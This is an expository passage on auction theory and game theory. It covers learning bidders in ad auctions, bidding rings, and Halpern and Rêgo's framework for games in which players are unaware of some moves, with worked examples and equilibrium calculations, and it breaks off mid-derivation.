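The weighted average requires bidders to agree on the probabilities for each number and to know that they agree. In a busy market, a bidder can choose her bid without this agreement. Let *H*(*b*) be the chance that the highest rival bid is below *b*. In a first-price auction with private values, her expected profit is (*v* − *b*) × *H*(*b*), so *H* is all she needs to know about her rivals. Suppose that in past auctions a bid of 0.40 would have won half the time, 0.50 would have won 70 percent of the time and 0.60 would have won 80 percent. If her value is 0.8, her expected profits from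 these bids are 0.20, 0.21 and 0.16, so she should choose 0.50. The past results also reflect bids from rivals she is unaware of, as long as those rivals have been bidding.

This calculation has become more important since several big advertising exchanges, including Google Ad Manager, moved to first-price auctions, as *Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions* (2025) reports. But rivals adjust their own bids, so the record may not describe the next auction.

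In a mean-field equilibrium, each bidder treats the distribution of rival bids as fixed and makes her best bid against it, and the resulting bids follow the distribution that bidders assumed. *Mean Field Equilibria of Dynamic Auctions with Learning* (Iyer, Johari and Sundararajan, 2014) applies the idea to a long sequence of second-price auctions for identical goods, such as clicks on an advertisement. An advertiser does not know at first how often a click leads to a sale, and learns a little more each time she wins. Under the usual equilibrium concept, she would have to track what every rival might believe and how each would react to her bid today, a task that grows exponentially with the number of bidders.

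In the mean-field version, a bidder needs only her beliefs about her own value and the distribution of bids. Iyer and colleagues show that her best bid is her current estimate of her value plus the expected benefit of one more observation. If she thinks a click is worth 0.50 and expects what she learns from one more click to be worth 0.03 in later auctions, she bids 0.53. They prove that an equilibrium in which everyone bids this way exists under mild conditions. They also show that if everyone else follows this strategy in a finite market, the most one bidder can gain by deviating shrinks to zero as the market grows.

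The assumption about what bidders see is realistic for search advertising. Google gave advertisers a simulator that used past auctions to estimate how many clicks a given bid would bring, but never told them who their competitors were. Both the theory and the simulator, though, relied on the market staying roughly the same.

### Learning with low regret

Regret-based models drop the assumption that the market has settled. A bidder's regret is the difference between what she earned and what she would have earned with the best single bid, used every time against the same rival bids. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, say that a bidder with value *v* has at most *ε* regret if, for every fixed bid *b*′,

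average profit from her actual bids ≥ average profit from always bidding *b*′ − *ε*.

This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium if nobody's bid ever changes and *ε* is zero for everyone. Many simple learning algorithms bring regret close to zero over time, and some use only the bidder's own results.

Nekipelov and colleagues use the no-regret condition to infer what a click is worth to an advertiser from her bids. Suppose she received 100 clicks in a week for 50 dollars. A higher fixed bid would have brought 20 more clicks for 20 dollars more, and a lower one would have lost 20 clicks and saved 16 dollars. If she has no regret, a click is worth between 80 cents and 1 dollar to her, because she would have done better with the lower bid if it were worth less and with the higher bid if it were worth more. If her regret for the week may be as much as 2 dollars, the range widens to between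 70 cents and 1.10 dollars.

They applied this to a week of data from Microsoft's Bing search engine, using nine advertisers' accounts in one industry. They chose accounts that changed bids often, sometimes several times an hour, which suggests that software was bidding. In Bing's auction, advertisers with higher scores get better positions on the page, and each pays per click the smallest bid that would keep its position. Bidding one's value is not a dominant strategy there, and the advertisers bid on average about 60 percent of their estimated value. Almost 30 percent of an account's listings, which are advertisements with their own bids, had practically no regret. The rest were spread fairly evenly up to a regret of 0.4, which means earning only 60 percent of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Nekipelov and colleagues interpret these listings as still being in a learning phase.

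The data did not include the true values, so for each listing they chose the value that made regret smallest. The 60 percent figure therefore depends on the assumption that advertisers learn well, and for most listings even this value left some regret. Later tests support the approach. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) reports that Nisan and Noti (2017) predicted people's behaviour in experiments better with a refined version of the method than with classical models. Noti and Syrgkanis (2021) found the same for advertising auctions when conditions such as supply changed.

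Low regret is harder to reach when advertisers have budgets. Most then scale their bids up or down by a common factor so that the money lasts. Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026) prove in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* that no efficient method of setting these factors can guarantee every bidder low regret while keeping to the budgets. The proof assumes, as most computer scientists expect, that no fast algorithm exists for a class of problems that includes computing Nash equilibria. The result holds even if the platform coordinates all the bidders, and it covers advertisers who aim for a minimum return on their spending. In simulations with three bidders, two common kinds of bidding software went round in cycles, and everyone's regret kept growing. The impossibility result concerns the worst case and does not show that most markets behave this way. Yang and colleagues mention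 earlier work in which budget-conscious bidders settle down under stronger assumptions about the market.

### What past prices leave out

A bidder uses the value she has in mind to calculate both her regret and the profit that past prices imply. Suppose Cara, who has never thought of a right of way, bids 100 for the house in a second-price auction against three rivals who are unsure whether there is one and bid 95. She wins, pays 95 and believes she has made 5. Given the value she has in mind, no other bid would have earned more, so her regret is zero. If the right of way exists, the house is worth 80 and she has lost 15. She would not have discovered this risk from past sales, because if similar houses had sold for 95, she would have attributed the price to weak competition.

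Regret also measures a bidder's results only against a list of alternatives, which in these models are bid amounts. A bidder on eBay who always bids early may have no regret about how much she bid, although she would have won for less by bidding in the last seconds. Nekipelov and colleagues state that their only assumption is that "the players understand the rules of the game", which excludes a bidder who has never thought of waiting.

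Research on bidding rings has treated rivals' moves both as something bidders are unaware of and as something they are uncertain about. A ring is a group of buyers who agree that only the one with the highest value will make a serious bid. In a 2000 paper, Leyton-Brown and his co-authors assumed that outsiders did not know rings could exist. In their later work, everyone knows that rings are possible and assigns probabilities to their sizes. Suppose the auctioneer announces two participants, and one is an outsider with a value of 0.8. If she has never thought of rings, she bids 0.40. If she thinks the other participant is equally likely to be a single buyer or the front for a ring of four, she faces the same uncertainty as in the example with 2 or 5 bidders. She then bids about 0.48 under the scheme designed in the later work, in which ring members and outsiders bid by the same rule.

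If the ring had been active for years, the first outsider would also bid more after seeing a record of rival bids, even if she never found out why they were so high. In a one-off sale she has no such record, and she has no reason to use the formula for an unknown number of bidders because she believes she knows the number. An economist analysing that sale has to describe the auction both as the ring sees it and as the outsider sees it.

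## Writing down a game that its players see differently

A single game tree cannot show an auction both as a ring sees it and as an outsider sees it. Cutting from the ring's tree every branch that the outsider has never thought of does not solve this, because it loses the difference between an option that a player knows is unavailable and one that the player has never thought of. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2012), in *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior*, show this with an example in which two friends each choose a concert, and the second would most like to hear Mozart. If the Mozart concert is in another town and the second friend can get there only in the first friend's car, the second notices when the first keeps the car and can draw conclusions about the first friend's plans. If the concert is nearby but the second friend has never heard of it, and the first does not mention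 it, the second notices nothing and concludes nothing.

The second friend misses the concert in both cases, but has something to reason about only in the first. Similarly, a buyer who knows about a ring and was not invited to join can ask why, while an outsider who has never thought of rings cannot. The analyst therefore needs several game trees and a record of which players believe in which trees.

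### Three versions of one small game

Halpern and Rêgo first presented their method in 2006 and published the journal version in 2014. They explain it with the small game described earlier. A can go down, which ends the game, or across, which leaves A better off only if B then goes down rather than across. This time both players are aware of every move, but A assigns probability *p* to B being unaware of the option to go down. B knows that A has this doubt, and knows *p*.

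Halpern and Rêgo describe this situation with three augmented games. An augmented game is a game tree that also records, at each move, the awareness level of the player moving, meaning the courses of play that player can think of at that point.

The modeler's game has the same branches as the ordinary tree, with three complete courses of play: down; across then down; and across then across. Both players' awareness levels include all three. The probability *p* does not appear, because B really has thought of going down.

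A believes the game is different. It starts with a chance move, unseen by A, that makes B unaware with probability *p* and aware with probability 1 − *p*. A then chooses down or across. If A goes across, B moves at one of two points, depending on whether B is aware. The aware B has all three courses of play in mind, but the unaware B is missing "across then down". A's game still has a branch for going down at the unaware B's point, since A can think of that move, but the unaware B cannot choose it.

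The unaware B believes the game is smaller than it is, with A able to go down or across and B able to reply only by going across. In this smaller game, both players' awareness levels contain just two courses of play, because the unaware B cannot imagine that A has thought of a third.

A belief map links the three games. For every point in every game, it gives the game that the mover takes to be real.

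| Game | Point of play | Mover | Game the mover believes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modeler's game | Start | A | A's game |
| Modeler's game | After across | B | Modeler's game |
| A's game | After the chance move, whichever way it went | A | A's game |
| A's game | After "aware" and across | B | Modeler's game |
| A's game | After "unaware" and across | B | Unaware B's game |
| Unaware B's game | Start | A | Unaware B's game |
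| Unaware B's game | After across | B | Unaware B's game |

The table also shows what the players think about each other. In A's game, the aware B believes in the modeler's game, and A starts the modeler's game believing in A's game. The aware B therefore knows about A's doubt, as in the story. A player's awareness level does not by itself determine which game the player believes in. In the modeler's game, both players are aware of every move, but only A believes in a game that opens with a chance move.

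Small changes to the story change how many games are needed. If A had never thought of B's move down, two would be enough, the modeler's game and the smaller game that A would believe in. If B really were unaware of the move and A were still unsure whether B knew of it, the analyst would need four. B would then be unaware in the modeler's game, so the aware B whom A considers possible could not believe in that game and would need a separate one.

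A game with awareness has three parts: a collection of augmented games, a modeler's game chosen from that collection, and a belief map *F*. If *F*(Γ, *h*) = (Γ′, *I*), the player who moves after history *h* in game Γ believes that the true game is Γ′ and that play has reached one of the histories in the information set *I*. An ordinary game is the special case in which the collection contains only the modeler's game and every player is aware of all of it.

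### Conditions on what players can believe

Halpern and Rêgo place 25 conditions on the games and the map. Many are routine, but a few affect how an analyst describes an auction.

A player cannot believe that others are aware of a possibility he is unaware of himself. The game he believes he is playing contains exactly the courses of play he is aware of, and no player in that game is aware of any others. So if a bidder is unaware of some possibility, the analyst can leave it out of everything that bidder believes about the others.

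A player who can think of a course of play at one point can still think of it later, and the game the player believes is being played changes only when the player becomes aware of something new. The model therefore excludes bidders who read a warning in the listing and forget it by the last minute.

A player's beliefs must agree with the signals the player has received. Halpern and Rêgo treat an information set as all the points at which a player has received the same signals. The usual reading, that it contains the points a player considers possible, fails when players are unaware. In their example, Alice and Bob each choose twice between cooperating and defecting before either sees what the other has done, and Bob has never thought of defecting. After Alice's first choice, Bob's information set in the modeler's game includes the point where she has defected, because he would have seen the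 same thing either way, but he cannot consider that point possible. The belief map places him at a point in his own smaller game where he would have received the same signals. Likewise, a bidder whose screen shows that a rival has outbid her must believe in some course of play that leads to this message.

She must also be able to explain how play got there. At least one of the points she considers possible must be one the other players could have reached using only moves she believes they are aware of.

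Players may disagree about the probabilities of chance moves, although the modeler's game contains the true ones. Halpern and Rêgo see no reason why someone who learns of a possibility should also learn how likely it is. Because the probabilities can differ, the analyst can write down the house auction. The modeler's game opens with a chance move that decides whether the neighbour has a right of way. Ada's and Ben's games have the same move, but the right of way has a probability of one in four in Ada's and zero in Ben's. Cara's game has only one branch at that point, which she regards as a fact about the house.

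An analyst could instead rescale the true probabilities of the possibilities the bidder has in mind so that they sum to one. If the garden has neither problem with probability 0.5, a right of way with probability 0.3 and a shared drain with probability 0.2, a bidder who has never thought of drains would give the right of way a probability of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Heifetz and colleagues leave this rule optional because it is natural in some settings but not others.

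### Games without shared facts

The conditions so far still assume common knowledge of who moves after each history, which histories each player can tell apart, and what the payoffs are. Halpern and Rêgo show how to drop each of these assumptions, and then the assumption that all players are thinking about some version of the same underlying game.

| Assumption dropped | What a bidder may then wrongly believe | What she must still get right |
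|---|---|---|
| Who moves | An ordinary buyer made a bid that really came from the seller's friend | When it is her own turn |
| What others can tell apart | Rivals cannot see her earlier bids | What she herself can tell apart |
| Payoffs | A collector is buying in order to resell | Nothing further, though the analyst may require that payoffs depend only on moves in the underlying game |
| The underlying game | The sale follows quite different rules | Which moves she has when it is her turn |

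Dropping the last assumption also loosens the rule about what players can think others are aware of. A bidder may now think that a rival believes something she considers false, for instance that the site sometimes cancels sales. She still cannot think that he believes he has a move that she thinks he lacks. The definitions of strategy and equilibrium stay the same, as does the proof that an equilibrium exists. But the game becomes harder to write down, because the collection needs more games when the players' views of the game have less in common. Halpern and Rêgo note that the collection may even be infinite.

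### Players whom others have never thought of

Feinberg (2021), in *Games with Unawareness*, writes an ordinary game for every chain of views instead of using a belief map. There is one game as Alice sees it, one as Alice thinks Bob sees it, one as Alice thinks Bob thinks she sees it, and so on. Heifetz and colleagues object that even an ordinary game then needs infinitely many copies of its tree. But for games in which everyone moves once, Feinberg proves that only finitely many of the games differ if nobody, at any level of the chain, credits another player with more awareness than that player has. Feinberg also allows players to forget.

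A larger difference arises when one player is unaware that another exists. In one of Feinberg's examples, Alice's bakery supplies Bob's coffee shop. On Monday morning Bob notices roadworks that give the day's delivery an even chance of failing. Alice doesn't know about them, and her contract lets her deliver on Tuesday at the full price if something unforeseen gets in the way. If Bob keeps quiet, Alice sets out on Monday and he gets 2 or −2, an average of 0. If he calls her, she delivers on Tuesday and he gets −2. Alice also has an employee, Carol, whom Bob is unaware of. Carol has seen the roadworks too and can text Alice. If she does, Alice delivers on Tuesday and Bob gets −2 even if he keeps quiet.

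Bob's figure of 0 is therefore right only if Carol does not text. Feinberg requires such a match for every missing player, so each result in the game Bob has in mind must also be a result of the full game with some move by Carol filled in. A game with fewer players has no definite payoffs until somebody fills in the missing moves, and Feinberg imposes the condition so that a narrower view of a game does not introduce new payoffs.

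Under the stricter rule in Feinberg's (2005) *Games with Incomplete Awareness*, every game that left out a player filled in the same default action for that player. Halpern and Rêgo objected that it is not clear what the default should be in general, or why two people who have both never thought of Carol should assume the same one. The 2021 version deals with the second objection by letting the filled-in move vary with the view and with the other players' moves. The first objection still stands, since the analyst still has to choose the move.

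In Halpern and Rêgo's own model, the analyst must also decide what Carol's absence from Bob's game amounts to, but does so while drawing the tree. Every course of play that a player has in mind must be a complete course of play in the underlying game, so Bob's game can omit Carol only if the underlying game has some courses of play in which she never moves. When Schipper draws the bakery story in this form, the opening chance move has three branches: no roadworks, roadworks that Carol does not notice, and roadworks that she does notice. Bob has only the first two in mind.

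In an auction this decision is usually easy. A bidder who has never thought of some rival treats the auction as if that rival had made no bid, so the ordinary formulas apply with one bidder fewer. The decision is harder when the sale depends on something the missing person does, as with an escrow agent, who holds the payment until the goods arrive. A buyer who has never thought of the agent assumes that the payment reaches the seller, so the natural default is that the agent releases it.

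### Information sets that lie in a smaller tree

Heifetz and colleagues build the belief map into the information sets. They start with a full tree of physical moves and a family of smaller trees cut from it. A player's information set at a point in one tree may lie in a smaller tree. The tree containing the set represents what the player can think of, and the set consists of the points the player cannot tell apart.

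The A and B game needs only two trees in this form. The full tree opens with the chance move that makes B aware or unaware, and the smaller tree leaves out B's move down. A's information set lies in the full tree and covers both outcomes of the chance move. The aware B's set also lies in the full tree, and the unaware B's lies in the smaller one. Schipper prefers this form because an information set again contains the points a player considers possible. For example, Bob's set after Alice's first choice no longer includes the point where she has defected.

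The form can also represent a player's wrong guess after a surprise. A bidder who loses in the last second to software she has never heard of might conclude that the seller was bidding against her. Her information set then lies in a tree that includes bids by the seller, which were impossible in the actual auction.

Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, rule out such guesses with two conditions. A player at a point in one tree must believe that play is in that tree or a smaller one, and the points she considers possible must include the one that play has actually reached. They need the second condition because even players who remember everything may make up past events to explain how they got where they are. Without it, randomizing over whole plans is no longer equivalent to randomizing move by move, an equivalence that most work on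 games with several moves assumes. But the condition is demanding, and Bob fails it at his second choice if Alice has defected, because he cannot have in mind the point that play has reached. An analyst who expects bidders to misread surprises, or not to notice hidden moves, needs the looser rules.

### Writing down an online auction

The sale with a ring is a small example. The auctioneer announces two participants in a first-price auction. One is an outsider who has never thought of rings. The other is either a lone buyer who has also never thought of them, or the front for a ring of four, who knows that the outsider is unaware of rings.

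The first step is to describe the sale as an all-knowing observer would, with its participants, moves, chance events, signals and payoffs. The participants include people who never bid but can affect the result, such as the seller. If some bidder may not have thought of a participant, a chance move decides whether that participant turns up, so that some courses of play leave them out. Halpern and Rêgo's definitions cover finite games, so the list of possible bids must be finite, such as whole pennies up to some maximum. In the ring sale, chance first decides whether the other participant is a lone buyer or a front, then draws the values, and then both participants bid.

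Next, for each participant at each point where they move, the analyst lists the courses of play they can think of and draws the game they have in mind. The analyst then asks which game each player in that game believes in, and repeats this until no new games turn up. For the ring sale, this gives two games.

| Game | Bidder | Game the bidder believes in |
|---|---|---|
| Modeler's game | Outsider | Game without rings |
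| Modeler's game | Lone buyer | Game without rings |
| Modeler's game | Ring's front | Modeler's game |
| Game without rings | Outsider or lone buyer | Game without rings |

If the front thought that the outsider might have heard of rings, she would believe she was playing a third game, which opened with a chance move like the one in A's game. We would need a fourth game to represent the view of the informed outsider she considers possible.

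Then mark the moments at which awareness can change. In an online auction these are usually the following:

- A bidder reads the listing or the rules. A notice that participants may bid on behalf of groups would bring rings to the outsider's mind, if she reads it.
- The seller answers a question in public. Everyone who sees the answer learns of the possibility and can also work out that others have learned of it.
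- A rival makes a visible move. Halpern and Rêgo point out that A's going across might itself make B aware of going down, and that investors who use a new strategy may reveal it to others. A bidder who is alone in knowing a tactic has to allow for this, so the tree must show what each use of the tactic reveals.
- The site displays something new, such as a box for a maximum bid.
- The result appears. This is too late for the current sale but matters if the same people bid again. *Self-confirming Games* (2017) adds information sets at the end of the game to record what players know and have in mind by then.

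Changes in awareness belong in the modeler's game. In a bidder's own game, she keeps her present view to the end because she cannot plan for a discovery she cannot yet imagine. Rêgo and Halpern (2007), in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, treat the way awareness changes as part of the description of the game, not as something the equilibrium determines. The analyst therefore has to specify it from evidence about bidders before solving the game.

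The same goes for the probabilities that a bidder attaches to a possibility she has just learned about. In the earlier example, giving even odds to a ring of four raised the outsider's bid from 0.40 to about 0.48. A notice about rings does not include the odds, so the analyst should try several probabilities and see how much the bid moves.

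## Finding an equilibrium when players believe in different games

The analyst can use the games and the belief map to work out what everyone will do. An ordinary strategy is a plan for every situation a player might face, and a player who may become aware of new possibilities cannot make such a plan. Suppose the outsider in the sale with a ring reads, just before bidding, a notice that some participants bid on behalf of groups. He could not have planned his response because he had not yet thought of rings.

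### Local strategies

Halpern and Rêgo therefore give each player several local strategies, one for each game the player might believe is the real one. The outsider has one for the game without rings and another for the game with them. Formally, a player's local strategy for a game Γ′ assigns a move, or a lottery over moves, to every point in any of the games where the player believes Γ′ is the real one. It must assign the same choice to any two such points that the player takes for the same place in Γ′.

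Halpern and Rêgo treat the outsider before the notice and the outsider after it as two different agents. The earlier agent never considers it possible that he will end up in another game, so he cannot prepare for it. The later agent cannot take back the earlier one's actions, such as a bid, and can only do his best from then on.

The two local strategies need not resemble each other. Heifetz and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks of a new motive for saving. Her best choice may be to go shopping before she thinks of it and to buy bonds or stocks afterwards, depending on her beliefs, and shopping is not an average of buying bonds and buying stocks.

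### Solving the small game

A generalized Nash equilibrium is a set of local strategies, each of which is a best response within the game that its owner believes to be real. Write EU(*i*, Γ′) for player *i*'s expected payoff in the game Γ′. The condition is that, for every player *i* and every game Γ′ that *i* believes in at some point,

EU(*i*, Γ′) with the equilibrium strategies ≥ EU(*i*, Γ′) with any other local strategy for *i* in Γ′.

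The payoff comes from Γ′ alone, but the other players in Γ′ follow their local strategies for the games they believe in when they move. If everyone believes in the same game, this is ordinary Nash equilibrium.

In the small game, A gets 1 by going down. If A goes across, A gets 2 if B then goes down and 0 if B goes across. A assigns probability *p* to B being unaware of the move down. Together, the two players have four local strategies.

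It is easiest to start with the smallest game, the one in which the unaware B believes. B can only go across there, so A would get 0 by going across and goes down instead. Next, the aware B believes in the modeler's game and gets 3 from going down and 2 from going across, so he goes down if he has the chance. A can now compare the two options in A's own game. Going across brings 2 if B is aware and 0 if he is not, which averages 2(1 − *p*), while going down brings 1. A should go across if

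2(1 − *p*) > 1, which means *p* < 1/2.

At exactly one half, A is indifferent.

| Whose local strategy | Equilibrium if *p* < 1/2 | Equilibrium if *p* > 1/2 | Another equilibrium, for any *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in A's game | Across | Down | Down |
| A, as the unaware B imagines A | Down | Down | Down |
| B, in the modeler's game | Down | Down | Across |
| B, in the unaware B's game | Across | Across | Across |
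| Actual payoffs to A and B | 2 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

When *p* is 0.6, the players forgo payoffs of 2 and 3 although neither has overlooked anything. A's doubt about B is enough.

The last column is the less convincing equilibrium of the ordinary game, and it exists for every value of *p*. The aware B plans to go across even though going down would be better for him, so A expects 0 from going across against either kind of B and goes down. Since B never gets to move, his plan still counts as a best response under the definition.

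### Ruling out empty threats

Ordinary game theory has the same difficulty with plans that nobody would carry out. One traditional defence of such plans is that a player might write a computer program to play the game and then walk away, leaving nobody to stop the program from carrying out a threat. This defence has some appeal in internet auctions, where software often does the bidding. But Rêgo and Halpern point out that it fails when awareness can change, because a player who discovers new moves has to write a new program, and once she can rewrite it, her threats are no longer credible. They conclude that games with unaware players need a stricter equilibrium concept even more than ordinary games do.

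They adapt sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982. A sequential equilibrium consists of strategies together with beliefs, which give a probability to each point in each information set. Given those beliefs, each player must choose a best response at every information set, even those that play never reaches. The beliefs must also fit the strategies. At information sets that the strategies make impossible to reach, the beliefs must be the limit of those that players would hold if everyone made mistakes, as the mistakes became ever rarer.

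Rêgo and Halpern's generalized version uses local strategies, and players have beliefs only about points in the game that they take to be real. In the small game, it requires B to choose well if A goes across, so the aware B must go down. This eliminates the equilibrium in the last column, and A goes across if *p* is below one half and down if it is above.

Meier and Schipper (2014), in *Bayesian games with unawareness and unawareness perfection*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They find that a Nash equilibrium survives when players are slightly unsure which actions their opponents are aware of if and only if nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy. A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. B's plan to go across is weakly dominated, since going down is better if A goes across and makes no difference otherwise.

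Second-price auctions have foolish equilibria too. Suppose two bidders know that their values are 0.9 and 0.8. If the second bids 1 and the first bids 0, neither can gain by changing their bid, and the second gets the object for nothing. But if she thinks there is even a small chance that the first bidder has never thought of bidding below his value, she might win at a price of 0.9 and lose 0.1. Bidding 0.8 would still beat a bid of 0 and would avoid that risk.

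We can also use sequential reasoning to work out when a player would want others to know what she is aware of. In an example by Rêgo and Halpern, player 1 can choose a safe move, which gives both players a payoff of 1, or a second move that he wrongly thinks player 2 is unaware of. He expects her to reply as an unaware player would, and his second move is best against that reply. She knows about the move and what he thinks, so she replies differently, and he gets −10 while she gets −1. She would gain by telling him beforehand that she knew about the move. If her payoff from that outcome were 3 instead of −1, she would gain by keeping quiet.

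### Why an equilibrium always exists

Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game with awareness has a generalized Nash equilibrium by turning it into an ordinary game in five steps.

1. Nature draws one game from the collection, and every game has some chance of being drawn.
2. The analyst removes any branch that the player who moves there could not actually take. In A's game, this removes the branch where the unaware B goes down.
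3. Each pair of a player and a game that the player believes in becomes a separate player. The small game has four: A with A's game, A with the unaware B's game, B with the modeler's game, and B with the unaware B's game.
4. Each of these new players has a single information set for all the points that it takes to be the same, whichever games they lie in. A with A's game moves at the start of the modeler's game and also in A's game, and cannot tell which of the two nature drew.
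5. Each new player receives the usual payoff if nature drew the game that this player believes in, and 0 otherwise.

The last step ensures that each player cares only about the game he believes in. If nature draws each of the three games with probability 1/3, the A who believes in A's game compares 2(1 − *p*)/3 with 1/3, which gives the same answer as before. The draw probabilities cancel out, so the Nash equilibria of the glued game are exactly the generalized Nash equilibria of the original.

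If the collection is finite, Nash's theorem then guarantees that the glued game has an equilibrium. If the collection is infinite, the glued game has infinitely many players. Such games need not have an equilibrium, but this one does because each player has only finitely many information sets, has perfect recall, and has a payoff that depends on only finitely many others.

The proof needs an extra step for sequential equilibrium. Rêgo and Halpern show why with a prisoner's dilemma in which A, who moves first, can also escape. Escaping ends the game and gives A 5, the best available payoff, so A always escapes and B never moves. In the glued game, B still needs a belief about what has happened if he has to move. Ordinary sequential equilibrium allows him to believe that nature drew A's game, where his payoff is 0 whatever he does, so cooperating is as good for him as defecting. But in the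 game he takes to be real, defecting always gives him a higher payoff.

Rêgo and Halpern solve this problem by specifying in advance which points in each information set the player who moves there considers possible, and allowing beliefs only over those points. They call the result conditional sequential equilibrium and prove that one always exists in glued games of this kind, so every game with awareness has a generalized sequential equilibrium.

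An equilibrium is less certain to exist if players must also be aware of whatever actually happens. Čopič and Galeotti, in *Awareness as an Equilibrium Notion*, make the players' awareness part of the equilibrium and require that nothing the players observe contradict that awareness. Here is one of their examples, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 4 | 8, 7 |
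| Bottom | 5, 9 | 10, 10 |

Suppose the row player has never thought of "right". The column player always does better with "right", so she plays a move he has not thought of, and no equilibrium of their kind exists. A generalized Nash equilibrium does exist, in which the row player expects "left" and plays "top" while the column player plays "right". The row player then gets 8 instead of the 6 he expected.

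### Should a player act alike in different games?

Halpern and Rêgo's definition does not connect a player's behaviour in one game to the same player's behaviour in another. Jing Li adds such a connection in a 2006 manuscript that Halpern and Rêgo discuss. Li requires a player to behave the same way at two information sets in different games if the player has the same moves in mind at both and both correspond to the same information set in the underlying game.

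This changes the solution of the small game. A has the same two moves at the start of A's game and at the start of the game the unaware B believes they are playing, so A must make the same choice in both. When *p* is below one half, this rules out the sensible equilibrium, in which A goes across but the unaware B would expect A to go down. If A goes across in both games, the unaware B must expect a move that, as far as he can see, leaves A a point worse off. If A goes down in both, A is making a best response only if the aware B is likely to follow the foolish plan of going across.

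Heifetz and colleagues object to a similar rule in a 2006 model by Tomasz Sadzik, which requires a less aware player's action to be an average of the actions of the corresponding more aware players. This rule can lead a player to believe that someone else is irrational. Li's rule seems more reasonable in a market where unaware players have often seen how others behave, even if they cannot explain it. In a one-off sale, it is hard to see how they would know this. Halpern and Rêgo considered imposing such a rule but found none that they thought should hold in all games.

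### Starting from the narrowest view

The approach used for the small game, which starts with the smallest game and works outwards, also applies more widely. Heifetz and colleagues prove this for Bayesian games with unawareness, which extend Harsanyi's method. In these games a type specifies what a player is aware of as well as what the player believes, and each type counts as a separate player. If there are finitely many players, types and actions, any equilibrium among the less aware types extends to an equilibrium of the whole game in which those types behave as before. The analyst can therefore solve for the least aware types first, hold their behaviour fixed, and move up to the more aware types.

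A player cannot react to types he has never thought of, but they must take his behaviour into account. Heifetz and colleagues call this "the tyranny of the unaware". In some games it gives the unaware player an advantage, much as if he had committed himself in advance.

The choice made at the lowest level can determine the choices at every level above it. In an example by Feinberg, Alice chooses a row and Bob chooses a column, and Alice's payoff is listed first.

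| | *b*1 | *b*2 | *b*3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*1 | 0, 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| *a*2 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| *a*3 | 1, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

The only ordinary Nash equilibrium is *a*2 with *b*1, which gives Alice and Bob 2 each. Both know all the moves, but Alice thinks that Bob doesn't know about *a*3, and Bob knows that she thinks so. The game she thinks Bob sees has only the first two rows. It has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, *a*2 with *b*1 and *a*1 with *b*2, and both players prefer the second. So she expects Bob to play *b*2 and plays *a*3, hoping for 4. Bob foresees this and plays *b*3. Alice gets 0, the lowest payoff she could have had, and Bob gets 1.

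If Alice had expected *b*1 instead, she would have played *a*2, and both would have received 2. The bad result depends on which equilibrium Alice picks in a game that neither of them is really playing. Feinberg chooses the equilibrium that is better for both, but the definition accepts either.

Feinberg shows that, for games in which everyone moves once, an analyst can replace the collection of games with a single Bayesian game by giving probability zero to everything a player has not thought of and then using Harsanyi's method. However, the ordinary Bayesian equilibria of this translated game allow more outcomes than Feinberg's equilibrium does. His equilibrium requires that if two views contain the same picture of the game, they also contain the same expected behaviour, and the Bayesian equilibria do not have to meet this condition.

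Even with that condition, the prediction depends heavily on the belief map. Rêgo and Halpern consider ordinary games in which everyone moves once, at the same time. A strategy in such a game is rationalizable if it is a best response to some reasonable belief about the other players. They prove that for any list of rationalizable strategies, one per player, some game with awareness has a generalized Nash equilibrium in which the players use exactly those strategies, even though all of them are aware of every move. An analyst who chose the belief map to fit the bids could therefore explain many different bids after the fact. The concept is more informative if the analyst has independent evidence of which game each bidder believes is being played.

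### A first-price auction with an overlooked bidder

Three bidders take part in a first-price auction. Their values are private, independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Bidder 1 has never thought of bidder 3. He believes that he and bidder 2 are the only bidders, and that bidder 2 believes this too. Bidders 2 and 3 know about each other and know what bidder 1 believes. Two games are enough to model this situation, one with three bidders and one with two.

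Bidder 1 believes in the two-bidder game, so he bids *v*/2, the equilibrium bid against one rival. The others take this as given. Bidder 1's bid is below *b* if his value is below 2*b*, so a bid of *b* up to 1/2 beats him with probability 2*b*. Suppose that bidder 3 bids a fraction *c* of her value. Bidder 2 then beats her with probability *b*/*c*, and bidder 2's expected profit is

(*v* − *b*) × 2*b* × *b*/*c*.

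Leaving out the constants, she maximizes (*v* − *b*)*b*². The derivative is zero when 2(*v* − *b*) = *b*, which gives *b* = 2*v*/3. Bidder 3 faces the same problem and uses the same rule.

This rule works up to *v* = 3/4, where the bid reaches 1/2. Bidder 1 never bids more than 1/2, so above that point bidders 2 and 3 compete only with each other. A bidder with value *v* now wins with probability *v*, and by the argument used earlier for an unknown number of rivals, her expected payment *v* × *b*(*v*) must rise with *v* at the rate *v*. At *v* = 3/4 the expected payment is 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. Adding up from there gives

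*v* × *b*(*v*) = 3/8 + (*v*²/2 − 9/32) = *v*²/2 + 3/32,

and therefore

*b*(*v*) = *v*/2 + 3/(32*v*) for *v* above 3/4.

The bidder with the highest possible value bids 0.594, but would have bid 0.667 if bidder 1 had known about all the bidders. Nobody gains by moving a bid from one side of 1/2 to the other. For a value above 3/4, (*v* − *b*)*b*² is still rising when *b* reaches 1/2, so a bid below 1/2 is worse. If a bidder with a value below 3/4 bid above 1/2, her expected payment would rise by more than the expected value of what she wins.

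The seller's average income has two parts. All three bids are below *b*, for *b* up to 1/2, with probability

2*b* × (3*b*/2)² = 9*b*³/2.

The density of the winning bid in this range is the derivative, 27*b*²/2. Multiplying by *b* and adding up from 0 to 1/2 gives 27/128, or about 0.211. Winning bids above 1/2 come from the higher of the two aware bidders' values, which has density 2*x*. They contribute

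∫ 2*x* × *b*(*x*) d*x* = ∫ (*x*² + 3/16) d*x*, taken from 3/4 to 1,

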